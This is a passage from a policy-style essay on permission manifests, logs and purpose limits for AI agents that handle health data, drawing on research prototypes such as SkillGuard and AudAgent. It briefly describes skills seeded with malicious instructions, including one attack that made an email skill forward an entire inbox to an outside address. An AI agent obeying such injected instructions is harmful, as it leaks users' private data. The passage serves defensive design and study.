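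MiniScope's main weakness is that it finds the least access needed for a plan the model writes. If the model decides to open a whole medical record to answer a question about iron, MiniScope will ask for the whole record. Only the user can then object, and MiniScope assumes that users decide sensibly. In its simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to answer a prompt for between 18% and 60% of requests, which could easily cause fatigue.

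### Permission lists for agent skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a job such as editing a Word document. Marketplaces offer more than a million of them. The skill format has an optional field that looks like a manifest, where the author lists tools. In the coding agent Claude Code, however, the field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking and leaves other tools available. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores the field.

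In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared this field with what skills could do. They used a language model to infer the abilities of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, based on each skill's files. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers they could read, only 770 listed any tools. Among those 770, 59% left out at least one ability, 39% listed one the skill didn't appear to need, and 22% matched. Some had both errors. The format has no term for reading passwords or access keys, though 13% of all the skills appeared able to do this.

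The 59% is partly unfair to skill authors, because the format is for listing which tools to pre-approve, not for describing the skill in full. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the scanner, and nobody outside has evaluated it. Their comparison with phones is still useful. Phone apps tend to request too much because Android blocks whatever they leave out, while skills tend to declare too little because leaving something out has no consequences.

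Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, propose that skills declare their permissions as phone apps do and that the agent's own software enforce them, so that a weather skill could not open private emails. They found little of this in the four agents they examined. One, IronClaw, had a permission system, but with only four broad permissions.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a working system for declaring and checking AI agents' permissions. Each skill has a manifest that marks permissions as "allow", "confirm" or "deny", and software checks every tool call against it. The system was tested on three coding agents using 50 skills, each in a clean version and in versions with malicious instructions added. It reduced the success rate of well-disguised attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% and of obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0%.

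With this protection, the agents processed 24.7% more text on average and completed 80.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 87.1%. The whole drop came from one agent, Codex, whose completion rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. The test automatically approved every request that the manifest covered, so attentive users might have stopped more attacks.

One successful attack made an email skill forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The skill already had permission to send email, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it. Pan and colleagues suggest that manifests should also name the web addresses a skill may contact. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that even a benign skill can do more than a particular request requires. A fixed list cannot reveal this.

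### Comparing an agent with its privacy policy

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) checks an AI agent's handling of personal data against the AI company's published privacy policy. Four language models break the policy into entries that list the type of data, how the company collects it, the purpose, who receives it, and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps the entries that at least three of the models agree on. While the agent runs, a program on the user's computer looks for personal data in the agent's traffic and compares it with these entries. The program can warn the user or block the transfer.

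In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details. The policy allowed the agent to process them, but the user had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged the agent's web search because it included a personal email address.

In another test, agents built on models from four companies all refused to type a Social Security number into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent built on GPT-4o still refused outright. None of the four companies' policies specifically protected these numbers, so Zheng and colleagues had to add their own rule for AudAgent to enforce.

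AudAgent adds only roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per task, but it found just 75% and 52% of the personal data in two sets of 100 texts. The experiments mostly covered identifiers, such as names and email addresses, and a diagnosis mentioned in passing is probably harder to detect.

AudAgent cannot properly check the purposes for which companies use data, because companies describe them in phrases such as "to provide and improve our services", which cover almost anything. It therefore checks only whether the agent used the data again during the task, and would not detect a company later using the same data for advertising. It also needs the agent's control program to run on the user's computer, so it could not monitor what happens inside a hosted service such as ChatGPT.

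### Four forms of declaration

These prototypes combine four basic forms of declaration, which would have caught different failures in health apps:

| Form | What it would have caught in health apps | What it misses in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list before use | Camera, microphone and calendar access that privacy policies omitted | Which records the model reads, and whatever users type |
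| A request at the time of need | Requests for location or contacts with no visible reason | Excess access that tired users approve |
| A log after use | Trackers contacting advertisers, and call histories copied to a server | Conclusions the model draws but does not save or send |
| A limit on purposes or inferences | Health data used for advertising, as the government alleged of GoodRx | Uses inside the company that nobody outside can observe |

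Health apps already had fixed lists, and software enforced or generated the accurate ones. A list drafted from an app's code would have shown Limbic's developers the microphone permission that a supplier's tool had added without their knowledge. It would not have revealed the trackers unless it also named data recipients. A fixed list cannot be used to tell a careful AI model from a careless one, since both may have the same tools.

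Asking for permission at the time of need works best when requests are rare and the reason is obvious. It could have exposed many of the unexplained location requests that Huckvale and colleagues found in NHS-approved apps, but would have done nothing about trackers, which usually need no permission. An agent may need many approvals for one task, and each can look reasonable even if the combination reveals something sensitive. Software that predicts users' choices would reduce the number of prompts, and a second model that checks each access beforehand could replace some of them.

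A log is the most informative form of declaration for an AI system because it would include even the unneeded lookups that Lee and colleagues could not detect from the models' answers. Researchers who capture an app's traffic are in effect making a partial log from outside. To catch what GoodRx allegedly did, a log would also need to cover the company's own servers, since staff uploaded some of the customer lists to Facebook. A log cannot prevent the first misuse, and it helps little unless someone reads it.

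Limits on purposes address the most serious harm in the health app cases, but history suggests they need a law behind them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt called P3P, which let websites declare their data practices in a form browsers could read. Nobody enforced the declarations, and few sites adopted it. Do Not Track, a browser signal, also failed because websites could ignore it. With a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, users can tell websites not to sell or share their data. Three US states have taken enforcement action over it, and compliance is slowly improving.

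Kochar and colleagues want the limit to be the task the user authorized, instead of a purpose the company writes for itself. This limit is harder to apply when the system has a memory. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that accumulated memory loosens the link between data and the purpose a company collected it for. A limit on inferences is also hard to apply fully. Software can refuse to save or send a guess that someone is pregnant, but it can't reliably stop the model from making it.

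### A sample declaration

A useful declaration would combine these forms. The example below uses invented companies and an invented health assistant that reads phone data and hospital records.

| Field | Declaration, version 3, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sources | Apple Health; one hospital portal chosen by the user; anything the user types or uploads |
| Categories | Apple Health: steps, sleep, heart rate. Portal: laboratory results, medications and conditions from the past two years, but no clinical notes. Typed text can contain anything. |
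| Purposes | Answering health questions and preparing for appointments. No advertising or model training. No use in chats on other subjects unless the user asks. |
| Recipients | Tern Cloud, which runs the model; Recordbridge, which connects to the hospital; anyone to whom the user sends a message |
| Retention | Copied records: deleted within 30 days of disconnecting. Chats: kept until the user deletes them. Access log: one year. |
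| Memory | Goals and preferences that the user has stated, all visible in one list. No test results or diagnoses. |
| Inferences | Saved: sleep and heart-rate trends, possible drug interactions. Never saved or sent: guesses about pregnancy, mental health or undiagnosed conditions. |

The seven fields don't have equal support:

| Field | Software can enforce | An auditor can check | Rests on trust |
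|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | No access to accounts the user hasn't linked | Whether the list of connections is complete | Little |
| Categories | The phone's data types, and the portal's if it offers separate scopes | Whether the company filters out older records and clinical notes | What the company does with sensitive typed text |
| Purposes | No health tools in other chats | Whether advertising or training systems contain health data | Uses in systems the auditor never sees |
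| Recipients | No connections to unlisted companies | Contracts and server logs | What recipients do with the data |
| Retention | Automatic deletion | Whether test records disappear on time | Backups and stray copies |
| Memory | No new entry without the user's approval | Whether the assistant remembers things missing from the list | Copies kept elsewhere |
| Inferences | Some blocking of banned topics, with errors | Saved profiles and outgoing messages | What the model works out while answering |

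Only the phone's data types are enforced independently of the assistant's company, because Apple controls the permission settings. The portal's scopes come close if the hospital offers narrow ones. For the other fields, the enforcement software runs on the company's own servers, so the auditor also has to check that the company has turned it on. Purposes and recipients, the fields that matter most to many users, depend heavily on auditors and trust.

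A log would complete the declaration. If the user asked why they had been so tired, the entry might read: "09:14, question about tiredness. Read: iron results from March and June, medication list. Sent to: Tern Cloud. Saved to memory: nothing." The user could see that the assistant had not read their heart rate or conditions. An auditor could use a test account filled with invented health data to check entries like this against the server's own records.

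### Objections

Drafting a manifest is cheap. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 to generate two sets of manifests for 296 servers, or about 17 cents per manifest, and writing one by hand took around 20 minutes. Auditing a company's servers costs far more, and SkillGuard shows that enforcement can make an agent less useful. A regulator could reserve full audits for assistants that read medical records. Developers can also reduce the work by following Google's advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* to give a model simple, single-purpose tools. A tool that can only fetch the latest iron result is easy to declare and check.

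A declaration can list so many data categories that users learn little from it. Enforcement makes this problem worse, because a company that fears its product will break has a reason to declare everything. Companies could counter it by publishing how often the system uses each category. Users learn much more from seeing that an assistant reads medications in 40% of health chats and insurance details in 0.1% than from seeing both on a list. A regulator could also require companies to drop any category that the system has not used for 90 days, which would penalize over-declaration as well as omission. The system could then request access to rarely needed categories when it needs them.

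Companies may not want to reveal their suppliers or the design of their systems. A declaration like the sample needs no code or model instructions, and the journaling app Rosebud already names AI companies that receive its users' data. Checkers may also withhold information. Pandey and colleagues have not released their scanner's instructions or its full results, which makes their figures hard to verify. The log is a stronger concern, because an entry about an HIV test is as sensitive as the test. Only the user should see the log by default, and the company should delete it on a published schedule.

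Companies change their products quickly, as OpenAI did with its health feature, and a declaration can go out of date even if its author changes nothing. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, 99% of the 2,871 skills that relied on outside software used at least one component without fixing its version, so an update to that component could change what the skill does. The researchers suggest that an independent assessor should sign each description and tie it to the exact version inspected.

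Enforcement also helps keep a declaration up to date, because under AgentBound a new function doesn't work until somebody adds it to the manifest. An AI company could likewise block the launch of any feature that reads a new category of data until the declaration lists that category. Old versions of the declaration should stay public, and the company should ask users again before it uses records they have already linked for a wider purpose.
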